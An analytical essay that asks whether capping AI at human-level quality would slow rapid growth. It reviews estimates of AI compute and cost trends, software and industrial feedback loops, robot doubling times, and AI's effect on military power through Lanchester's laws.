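Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast these gains have come. For six decades, computing hardware has done about 1.5 times as much per dollar each year. Investment in it has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year, mostly through many small improvements. Multiplying the three gives the yearly growth of effective compute:

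1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten and note that others, including Eth and Davidson (2025), arrive at faster growth. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply to 4.5, so they expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year.

Suppose a developer starts with enough chips for 100,000 AI workers of human quality, each costing $100 an hour to run.

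| Years | Workers if investment keeps growing | Workers on a fixed budget | Hourly cost of one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | $100 |
| 1 | 1 million | 400,000 | $25 |
| 2 | 10 million | 1.6 million | $6.25 |
| 3 | 100 million | 6.4 million | $1.56 |
| 4 | 1 billion | 26 million | $0.39 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 102 million | $0.10 |

The table assumes that a human-level AI worker always needs the same amount of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues doubt such projections mainly because more advanced AI may need much more compute, so the assumption is more plausible with a cap than without one. But hackers and defenders might still give each worker more and more time to think, and owners might use many of the chips for research instead.

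The projection of ten billion AI workers also depends on investment growing almost a hundredfold in five years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts current investment in AI chips in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A hundred times that would be tens of trillions, while the whole world produces a little over $100 trillion a year. Investment could not sustain that growth unless AI workers had already made the economy much larger.

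Algorithms improved threefold a year while AI companies were hiring quickly and buying far more compute for research. With the flat budget assumed in the fixed-budget column, progress would probably slow down unless AI researchers made up for the missing growth in staff and compute.

Even so, a quality cap would permit something close to the fixed-budget case. Genewein and colleagues calculate that a task needing $1 billion of compute today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They stress that AI work would become a cheap commodity even if the most advanced AI stopped improving.

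Prices have fallen faster than the estimated fourfold a year, though how much faster depends on the measure. Of two studies of what customers pay for a fixed score on a test, one found that the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year, and the other found the thirteenfold fall mentioned earlier. Over five years, a fourfold annual fall makes an AI worker about a thousand times cheaper, while a thirteenfold fall makes it about 370,000 times cheaper. The lower figure is safer for a projection because prices also reflect competition between suppliers, which can reduce profit margins only so far, and because a cheap model that matches an older one on a test may still be worse at a whole job.

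William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought project faster growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that the number of AIs of fixed ability could grow 25-fold a year, multiplying a 2.5-fold growth in compute by a tenfold fall in running costs. Some of that fall came from better chips, which the growth in compute already includes. They support the tenfold figure by assuming that running costs halve whenever effective training compute doubles, but one calculation in their footnote implies that halving them takes a fourfold increase. Running costs would then fall only about threefold a year and the number of AIs would grow about eightfold, close to the Google DeepMind estimate.

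### Whether the savings can feed on themselves

Most inventions speed up research only once. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the 1959 Xerox 914 photocopier. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those working on better photocopiers, but it did not lead to ever-faster improvement in photocopiers.

AI could be different because it might do the research itself. The idea-production equation from earlier applies here too, with A now standing for the efficiency of algorithms. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, so

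dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+λ)

Progress accelerates if φ + λ is above 1, or equivalently if the returns to research, r, are above 1. As 80,000 Hours explains it, doubling the research effort without adding chips must at least double the quality of the algorithms. This condition is much stricter than the one for the whole economy, where r only had to exceed the share of land because owners could also spend their output on more machines.

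Suppose that AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1) and halve the cost of an AI worker in six months. If r is 1.5, each further halving takes about four-fifths as long as the last. Any number of halvings would then take less than two and a half years in total, so the workforce would soon reach the limit set by physics or the hardware. If r is 0.5, each halving takes twice as long as the last. On the same chips, the developer's 100,000 workers would grow to about 1.1 million in five years, a large increase but not an explosion.

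Researchers disagree about whether the loop would accelerate, even when they use the same source. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho as showing that doubling research effort generally more than doubles software performance, and they see a roughly even chance of acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite the same survey for the weaker claim that such returns are possible, and call the evidence imperfect and mixed. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and proposes experiments to settle the matter. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing research tasks, such as its need for huge amounts of data and its difficulty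 learning on the job.

AI efficiency seems to have plenty of room to improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a person learns with about 100,000 times less computation than the next generation of large training runs would use, and they see no reason why the brain's efficiency should be the limit. A cap on quality would still allow all of this improvement.

AI's measured contribution to its own efficiency is still small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose improvements cut the training time of language models by 1%. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that equals about three days of ordinary progress. An 80,000 Hours article estimated that AI had made researchers at the leading companies perhaps 3 to 30% more productive. The article treats GPT-5 as a recent model, so the range is probably too low for the systems of late 2026. Higher productivity also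 doesn't speed up progress by the same amount if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

Even if the feedback loop faded, AI progress would probably jump at first. According to 80,000 Hours, fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI, while existing data centres could do the work of millions of competent engineers if AI matched their ability. Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automating AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and might compress ten. If efficiency triples each year, three years of progress would turn 10 million AI workers into 270 million.

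The evidence for a loop that runs through chips is stronger. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold and the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Each doubling of investment came with nearly five doublings of computing power, a far better return than Bloom and colleagues found for the economy as a whole. But chip factories take years to build, so this loop is slower than one that needs only software.

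80,000 Hours also notes that AI companies' revenue has grown four- to fivefold a year while their compute has grown three- to fourfold. These rates are not a reliable guide to growth under a cap, because the companies' models were getting better as well as more numerous. Without superintelligence, 80,000 Hours thinks the feedback loops might take five to twenty years instead of a few months. If so, a cap would give governments some extra time, but five years is still short for governments, many of which take longer than that to buy a warship.

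### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

An AI company with a million new researchers might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu examine whether this wait would stop the software loop. They define an intelligence explosion as runaway improvement in algorithms, which also causes runaway growth in the number of AIs. The AIs also become more intelligent only under an extra assumption, which the paper mentions in a footnote. The model therefore covers the kind of growth that a quality cap would allow.

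In the model, algorithms improve according to

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where θ is a constant, K is the compute available for research, and L is the number of researchers, human and AI. Better algorithms raise L because the company can run more AI researchers on its existing chips. K stays fixed. The function F has an elasticity of substitution, σ, like the production function in the discussion of bottlenecks, and γ is the weight it gives to compute.

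| How easily researchers replace compute | The software loop accelerates if |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ) · λ > 1 |
| With difficulty (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |

The last condition is very demanding because if φ were above 1, progress would accelerate without limit even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So the loop depends heavily on whether σ is above 1.

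The estimate uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on how much research compute each company used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should use much more compute as it gets cheaper.

The companies did so, and wages took up a shrinking share of their spending. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other. Jones and Tonetti found the opposite pattern in American business, where computers' share of income shrank as computers got cheaper.

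Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need full-scale experiments, meaning training runs about as large as those for the company's best model. Compute got cheaper, but models grew so much that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers were of little use without experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

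Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this practically assumes the number of full-scale experiments never changed. It is hard to learn from such data how companies trade researchers against experiments. The other estimate depends heavily on how they calculate the price of compute, and a different method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but in their own model any σ below 1 stops the loop unless φ is above 1.

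A quality cap would change the version with full-scale experiments in a way they do not discuss. Those experiments have needed more and more compute because each generation of models is larger than the last. Under a cap, developers would look for ways to train and run an equally good model with less compute, so each improvement would also reduce the compute needed for the next full-scale experiment. If algorithms became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both would grow together, how well one could replace the other would no longer matter, and the condition for acceleration would again be φ + λ > 1. A shortage of compute might therefore slow the search for cheaper AI less than the search for smarter AI.

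However, the cap could block one common way of cutting costs. Developers often make a cheap model by training it on the answers of a larger and better one. They could not make a human-level system cheaper this way if the cap prevented them from building anything above human level. It is hard to say how much of the past fall in costs depended on better models, but if much of it did, the cap would slow the fall.

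### A century of progress in a decade

Cheap AI researchers could also work on batteries, vaccines or weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, more likely than not, the decade after AI matched human researchers would bring as much technological progress as a century at the recent pace.

They use the same idea-production equation, with λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4. On those figures, the number of researchers has to grow by 4% a year just to keep productivity growing by 1.25%. To go ten times faster, the world would need 21.5 times as many researchers at once, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It would then have to add 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas got harder to find. After ten years, research effort would have grown by a factor of

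21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

Even in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows much more than this. The scenario assumes that training runs stop getting bigger and there is no software feedback loop, but efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and compute for running AI doubles every year. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in a decade, which in the paper's model brings more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises the growth needed for a century of progress to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten millionfold.

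None of these steps needs AI smarter than people. In the calculation, the AI researchers' ability stays fixed, and every gain goes into running more of them. But AI must match human researchers at almost all of their thinking before the decade begins. A cap would allow this if set at the level of the expert in each field, but not if set at the level of the median person.

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat smarter AI as a bonus that could speed up progress much further. To show how much one exceptional mind can be worth, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. The example supports capping AI at the level of an ordinary expert, but a cap at the level of the best person would allow ten thousand AIs as capable as Kasparov.

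The century of progress also depends on a workforce ten million times larger hitting diminishing returns no faster than a human one does. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative, credited to the economist Philip Trammell, in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel and progress has to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. The pace of progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. If effort grew fivefold a year, progress would reach about 13 times its normal pace by the end of the decade and average about seven times, giving 70 years of progress instead of 300. The 70-year figure doesn't yet allow for ideas getting harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case for a full century is no longer clear under this alternative.

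Laboratories limit research more than the model implies. In the model, thinking has a weight of 0.7 in research, and physical work and equipment together have a weight of 0.3. The elasticity of substitution is 1, so enough extra thought can make up for any shortage of equipment. If the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited thought in today's laboratories would raise research effort only 3.3-fold and the pace of progress about 2.5-fold. A century of progress would then take at least forty years, whether or not the AI was cleverer than people.

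MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, hardly need laboratories, and that simulations and old data could replace many experiments in others. They think it would also be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best experiments. They expect the number of laboratories to grow too, as people move into experimental work, perhaps under AI managers, until robots can do it.

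## How fast robots and factories could multiply

AI workers that can only think still need people to build their laboratories, chip factories and power stations. That would change if robots could do physical work as well as people, because robots could then build the factories that make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast this loop could run. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

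Davidson and Hadshar expect the feedback loop in robots and factories to start later than the loops in AI software and to run more slowly. Office work leaves plenty of documents for AI to learn from, while data on physical work are expensive to collect. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but manufacturers would need years to produce the first million good robots. Davidson and Hadshar also think robot technology improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

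### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. For example, a warehouse worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone while an AI system watches and suggests better ways to do the work. Other systems would plan production and coordinate people across large projects. None of this requires new machines, so it could spread fairly quickly if workers and regulators accepted it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold.

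| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | Within a firm, the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work |

The three factors multiply to twelve, which they round down. Doubling the manual workforce looks optimistic, since most of the world's workers already do manual work. New workers would also have to share the existing machines, so they would add less output than existing workers do. With no new workers and the other two factors at the low end of their ranges, output would grow to only about two and a half times its starting level. Over ten years, that is still growth of nearly 10% a year.

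In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Together, the factories must be able to make all the machines they contain, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Many early robots would probably be humanoid, because people designed today's workplaces for human bodies. Specialised machines would later do most jobs better.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, because some small animals reproduce that quickly. A fruit fly population can double in days, and a rat population in about six weeks.

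Extrapolating from falling costs provides a check on how fast robots could multiply. If humanoid robots used energy as efficiently as human bodies, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times as many as have been built. As the number of robots grew to that level, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. No factory will copy itself in under a second, so the extrapolation clearly fails somewhere before a billionfold increase. The first few doublings are safer to rely on, and governments would have to deal with them first.

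### How long the first doubling would take

One way to estimate the first doubling is to compare what factories are worth with what they produce. If all their output could become new factories,

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

where value added is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. Davidson and Hadshar print their American figures in billions of dollars instead of trillions, and their summary table has the fraction upside down, but neither slip affects the result. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series puts value added in manufacturing at $2.67 trillion in 2022. The bureau's data on fixed assets, as copied in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, value the industry's buildings, equipment and other fixed assets at $5.46 trillion that year. Dividing gives

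5.46 ÷ 2.67 ≈ 2.0 years

Davidson and Hadshar consider the extra cost of building factories quickly a small factor, because builders in a hurry have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year. The figures also leave out the cost of labour, but they expect the gains from running factories day and night to outweigh it. Finally, they think "superhumanly smart and motivated" AI could make factories two to four times as productive, which would shorten the first doubling to a year or less.

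The two-year figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that all manufacturers could make machines, including those, such as breweries, that could not. In 2023, makers of machinery owned only 6% of American manufacturing's fixed assets, so industry would first have to change much of what it makes. It would also need more mines, and American mining had another $2.1 trillion of fixed assets, according to CEIC. However, the doubling could also be faster than estimated, because new factories would start adding to output before the two years were over. If they took no time to build, the doubling would take 1.4 years if they never wore out and 1.8 years if a tenth of them wore out each year.

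Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that a $100,000 humanoid robot could pay for itself in five months. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours, and if it were also twice as productive as the average person, its work would be worth $240,000 a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from a salary of $50,000, subtracts $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, and also gets a payback time of less than six months.

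That is too fast, as Davidson and Hadshar explain. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads that cost over about ten years. But for the number of robots to double in one year, the factories have to double too, and the price of that year's robots has to cover the whole cost of the new ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that $30,000 of the $100,000 pays for factory buildings and tools. If robots double every T years, that charge grows by a factor of 10/T. Each robot has to earn enough in T years to pay for one more, so in thousands of dollars

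240 × T = 70 + 30 × (10 / T)

which gives a T of about 1.3 years instead of five months. Speed has a further price. A new factory normally takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require builders to finish in weeks.

After these corrections, Davidson and Hadshar arrive at one to two years. They then halve this because AI could do the engineering and office work that may make up half the cost of a robot. They trust this method less than comparing capital with output. Elsewhere in the note they expect the first doublings to take "a few years, rather than months or decades", so they do not treat one year as a firm estimate.

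### The same estimate under a quality cap

A cap at human quality would rule out superhuman management. If that eliminated the entire two- to fourfold gain, the first doubling would take about two years instead of one or less.

But this probably overstates the effect of the cap. Davidson and Hadshar base the gain on their figures for the first stage, in which better direction doubles workers' output and triples firms' output. Those figures mostly compare average workers and firms with the best existing ones, so an AI manager as good as the best human factory manager could deliver much of the gain. It makes sense to assume the whole gain is lost if AI is capped at the level of the median person, but if the cap is at the level of the best person in each field, the first doubling would probably take between one and two years.

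The calculation for humanoid robots gives a similar answer. If each robot were only as productive as an average worker, it would earn $120,000 a year, and T would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 years. The cap would not remove the saving on engineering and office work, because that saving requires cheap AI labour, not superhuman AI.

How the growth rate changes from here depends on how fast robots get cheaper. If they cost half as much to make, the same output buys twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates were one to ten doublings for the chemical industry, two to ten for energy and about three for the economy as a whole. They expect one to five for robots.

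The table below is an illustration, not a forecast, of how large an industry would grow from a starting size of 1 if it no longer needed human labour.

| Years | Starts at one year per doubling, speeds up twofold after every three doublings | Starts at two years, speeds up twofold after every three | Starts at two years, speeds up twofold after every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
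| 5 | 256 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | Past any physical limit | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | – | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | – | 256 | 32 |

If the cap lengthens industry's initial doubling time from one year to two, industry takes ten years instead of five to grow 256-fold. Those extra five years would matter a lot to a government. But even the slower industry grows by about 41% a year from the start, which is above the threshold for explosive growth.

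The estimates of falling costs come from industries in which people did all the learning, so they already describe what human-quality engineers can do. They give no reason to expect slower learning than estimated under a cap, though superhuman engineers might learn faster.

A stronger reason to doubt the middle column is that engineers would have less time to learn from each doubling. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, or by half about every three doublings. But those doublings came roughly three years apart, which gave engineers time to see what broke. By the end of the middle column, industry would be doubling every six months. A million AI engineers could study the failures, but they couldn't find out in six months how a bearing wears over five years. If industry needed five doublings to double its growth rate, it would take 13 years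 to grow 256-fold.

The share of output that owners reinvest matters about as much as the cap. A two-year doubling assumes that all output goes into expanding industry, with nothing left for consumers. In an example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, automated factories can copy themselves in two years but use only three-quarters of their capacity to do so. Their number then doubles every two and a half years, growing 32% a year. If they used half their capacity, doubling would take 3.4 years and growth would be 22% a year, below the explosive threshold.

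### From a few thousand robots to a billion

All these calculations start from an industry that robots can already run, which is a long way off. When Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. A 256-fold increase from 100,000 would give about 26 million robots, which is small compared with the world's more than three billion workers. Going from 100,000 to a billion would take more than 13 doublings, or about 27 years if each doubling takes two years.

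The early doublings could be much faster than that, because outside investors could pay for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse put output at around 10,000 humanoids a year and consider what it would take to make a billion a year. That is about ten times the number of cars the world builds each year, but a car weighs roughly ten times as much as a humanoid robot, so the total weight would be similar. If costs fell as they have for solar panels, a $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500 by the time output reached a billion a year.

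Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times of high demand. But their makers could take workers, steel and electricity from the rest of the economy. When all of industry has to double, there is no such outside supply. The world's stock of industrial robots, now about four million, took six years to double.

Robots are also still clumsy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They mention a surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane inside, although their source is the manufacturer's advertisement and a human surgeon controls the machine. If such examples are typical, the mechanical parts are good enough and robots mainly lack good control, which AI of human quality should be able to help with. But a system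 that reasons as well as an engineer won't necessarily be able to control robot hands as well as a plumber uses his own, and surgical robots are far too expensive for most jobs. If good control came ten years after AI had learned to do office work, the industrial explosion would start ten years later, with or without a cap.

Each robot also needs computing power. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, matching a human brain takes about 0.6 of an H100 chip, which would draw about 440 watts. A billion robots with that much computing power would need more than 600 million H100s and about an eighth of the electricity the world now generates. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware could run only 100 million workers, and those chips already have other uses.

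Computing power may not limit the first few million robots, because stacking boxes surely takes less computation than a whole human mind, and chips are becoming more efficient. It would matter later, because chip production would have to keep up with robot production, and chip factories are among the slowest to build.

### Factories, permits and raw materials

Factory construction can grow very fast for a while, as it recently did in the United States. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series, spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, or 42% a year before adjusting for inflation. It then slipped to $219 billion in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, spending fell in every quarter from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, by about a fifth in total, according to the bureau's *Real Private Fixed Investment*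 series.

These figures show no sign of an industrial explosion so far. They are weak evidence about what would happen once robots could staff new factories, because companies today build factories only when they have a plan for finding workers and customers. The figures are more useful for showing how far manufacturing is from explosive growth. In 2025, American manufacturers added buildings worth about 4% of their existing fixed assets. To double those assets in two years, they would have to add roughly 50% a year in buildings and equipment combined.

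MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a high-tech factory or power station usually takes one to three years to build once the permits are in place. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. Permits can add years. If each automated factory in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example had to wait two years for a permit before spending two years copying itself, growth would fall from 32% a year to about 15%. Companies could avoid some of the delay by applying well in advance.

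MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow permits would be very costly, and that a country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry. But until some country does so, permits would slow factory growth no matter how good the AI running the factories is.

Davidson and Hadshar think energy and raw materials leave a lot of room for growth. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much as people use today. They add that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or dug deeper.

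The supply of copper could limit this growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that enough solar panels for a hundredfold increase in energy would contain about 20 billion tons of it. Known deposits and those geologists expect to find hold about 6.6 billion tons. If panels keep using as much copper as they do today, that would be enough for roughly a thirtyfold increase, which the industry in the middle column of the table reaches in its eighth year.

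MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that ordinary rock contains thousands of times more copper than anyone would need, and that engineers could probably find alternatives. Both claims are true, but ordinary rock is only about 0.006% copper, so miners would have to process around 17,000 tons of it for each ton of copper. Copper would also become scarce well before the deposits ran out, because a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Miners had decades to respond to past shortages because the world economy grew by only a few per cent a year, and they would have much less time to supply an industry that doubled every two years.

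Energy could also limit the later doublings. A solar panel today takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. An industry that ran on solar power could therefore double every two years, but not every few weeks without much better panels or another source of power.

### Which stages need more than human design ability

AI as good as human experts would be enough for the first stage. Good foremen and factory managers already know how to make ordinary workers more productive, but there are too few of them for each worker to have one. AI capped at expert level could fill that gap. Lowering the cap to the level of the median person would remove most of the benefit, since an average person's advice would not turn an average firm into one of the best.

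The second stage is harder to judge, because nobody has yet designed a cheap robot that can do everything a manual worker can. Davidson and Hadshar point out that the human body proves such physical ability is possible, but human-quality engineers might still be unable to build a robot that has it. Human engineers have made steady progress, though. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% in a year, when the bank had expected 15 to 20%. Far more engineers of the same quality would probably speed this up, at least until they had to wait for physical tests.

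Nanotechnology is the stage most likely to need superhuman design. The engineer Eric Drexler published a detailed analysis of it in 1992, and more than thirty years later nobody has built a general-purpose machine of the kind he described. Biology might offer an easier route, since people already alter bacteria to make drugs such as insulin, and AI biologists of human quality could take that work further. But designing an organism that can build a power station would be much harder than altering bacteria to make insulin.

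A quality cap would therefore probably delay the time when robots and factories could double in number within days or weeks, perhaps by decades. It would do much less to stop them doubling every two or three years once AI could control robots well enough to run factories. At two years per doubling, a country with a thousand automated factories at the start of a government's four-year term would have four thousand by the end.

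## What mass human-level AI would do to military power

A country whose factories doubled every two years would soon make more weapons than its soldiers could operate. Drone units already have a version of this problem, because one person usually flies one aircraft at a time. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats human attention as the limit on how many drones a force can use. A cap at human quality would still allow an AI that flew a drone as well as an ordinary trained pilot, and such an AI would remove this limit.

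### Where armed forces lack people and where they lack hardware

Extra AI workers would help an armed force most where skilled people are scarce, as they often are in a headquarters. The staff there collect reports, develop and compare plans, and write orders. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes an American staff system that still follows a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, and claims that AI can cut decision time from days to minutes. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, the US Air Force asked an AI system to draw up courses of action for a complex operational problem (Richards and Arrington, 2026, *The Machine Staff*).

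With enough compute, a battalion of 600 soldiers could have thousands of AI planners, but most of them would soon run out of useful work. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation study, Burdette and colleagues (2026) expect armies to keep the present compromise, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. According to ScienceBlog's report on the study, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they expect this because commanders lack information more than they lack thinking. A platoon and its headquarters each know things the other doesn't. Even a superintelligent system could not analyse information it didn't have, so armies would lose little here if AI were capped at human quality.

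Intelligence agencies are in a similar position. More AI analysts could translate every intercepted call and look at every satellite picture, but they could not analyze what no sensor had recorded. An enemy could also use AI to confuse them. The RAND study describes hypothetical software that runs swarms of decoys, fakes radio traffic and moves troops when no satellite is overhead.

Weapons research needs both people and hardware. Rewriting a drone's software to counter new enemy jamming takes mainly engineers, while developing a new missile also takes prototypes and test flights. Human engineers can already move quickly when the hardware is cheap. Xen and Creedican's essay *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, which urges the United States to rebuild its forces around drones, reports that the better short-range drone teams in Ukraine doubled their reach in a year, to more than 50 km.

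| Work | Main shortage today | Main shortage if capped AI workers were plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work and intelligence | Trained planners and analysts | Sensors, communications and commanders' time |
| Cyber operations | Expert operators | Ways into well-defended networks |
| Weapons research | Engineers, prototypes and tests | Prototypes and tests |
| Crewless vehicles | Operators and vehicles | Vehicles, onboard chips and radio links |
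| Production | Factories, parts and workers | Factories and parts, until robots can build both |

### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers are worth compared with quality. Suppose that two forces shoot at each other from a distance, that every unit can hit any enemy unit, and that it moves on to another target after each kill. Let X and Y be the numbers of units left on the two sides, and let q be the number of enemy units that one unit destroys per minute. Then

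dX/dt = −q(Y) · Y  and  dY/dt = −q(X) · X

It follows that q(X) · X² − q(Y) · Y² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger value of

strength = q · N²

wins. This is the square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through. Three times the numbers therefore offset nine times the quality.

If X wins, the number of its units left at the end is

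√(X² − Y² · q(Y)/q(X))

where X and Y are now the starting numbers. If 2,000 drones meet 1,000 equally good ones, the larger side finishes with √(4,000,000 − 1,000,000), or about 1,732. It has lost 13% of its force and destroyed the whole of the other.

The linear law applies when extra units can't all fight at once. In a battle between two lines of spearmen, each man in front fights one opponent at a time while the rest wait behind. The law also applies to artillery that fires blindly into an area, because a larger force in that area suffers more hits. Under this law, strength is q · N, and the 2,000 would finish with only 1,000.

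| Numerical advantage | Quality it offsets, square law | Quality it offsets, linear law | Winner's survivors at equal quality, square law | Winner's survivors at equal quality, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 times | 2 times | 87% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 9 times | 3 times | 94% | 67% |
| 5 to 1 | 25 times | 5 times | 98% | 80% |

The square law suits tanks, ships or aircraft that take aimed shots at each other in the open, but not whole armies, because most of an army's units are out of the enemy's range at any moment. Analysts sometimes compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that concentrating a force also stops helping once another unit would take up the space that the others need to move and fire.

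One-way attack drones fit neither law well, because each can be used only once and destroys at most one target. Models of naval missile combat fit better, because they limit how many missiles the defender can shoot down in each salvo. If a ship can stop 20 drones at once, an attack by 20 will do no damage, but an attack by 25 may sink it.

Under the square law, doubling q has the same effect as having 41% more drones, while under the linear law it has the same effect as having twice as many. A cap on AI quality therefore matters least in battles where a force can concentrate its fire. Better AI might not double q, because q also depends on sensors, warheads and armour.

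However, only weapons that take part in the fight count towards N. A million AI planners in a data centre do not add to N, and at best they raise q a little. AI workers add to N only when somebody has built a machine for each of them to control.

### Cheap aircraft against better ones

The RAND study applies the square law to an example from 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, was about nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. By the square law, three Mustangs for every jet would have cancelled that advantage. Burdette and colleagues suggest that a ninefold advantage is probably about the largest any force can expect over a capable enemy.

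In a modern version of the example, ScienceBlog pits 300 superb robotic fighters against 950 simpler ones, with the same difference in lethality. The smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the larger one 950², or 902,500. The larger force wins with about 300 aircraft left, after losing about 650 to destroy 300. It would have lost if it had started with fewer than 900.

Three decent aircraft used to cost more than one excellent one. The RAND study estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. Under the square law, three of these fighters would offset a ninefold difference in quality, at about 64% of the price of one J-20. With an exponent of 1.5, it would take 4.3 of them, at 92% of the price, and under the linear law it would take nine, at nearly twice the price.

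One pair of aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for a general limit on quality. Allied pilots also shot down many Me 262s during takeoff or landing, a tactic neither law accounts for. Nobody knows whether superhuman AI could do better than nine to one. If it made each aircraft a hundred times as lethal, a capped opponent would need ten times as many aircraft, more than a price advantage of 4.7 would buy. This is the best military argument that a cap would matter, though it concerns a war in which only one side keeps to the cap.

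According to RAND's summary of the study, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, quantity "could gain a significant edge" over quality for some purposes, but expensive systems will still have important roles.

### Biddle's objection

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks that counting forces and comparing weapons both leave out too much. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) says his 2004 book *Military Power* sorted theories of victory by whether they were about numbers, technology or force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has. A 2005 scholarly review of the book, also titled *Military Power*, says he gives force employment as large a role as numbers or technology.

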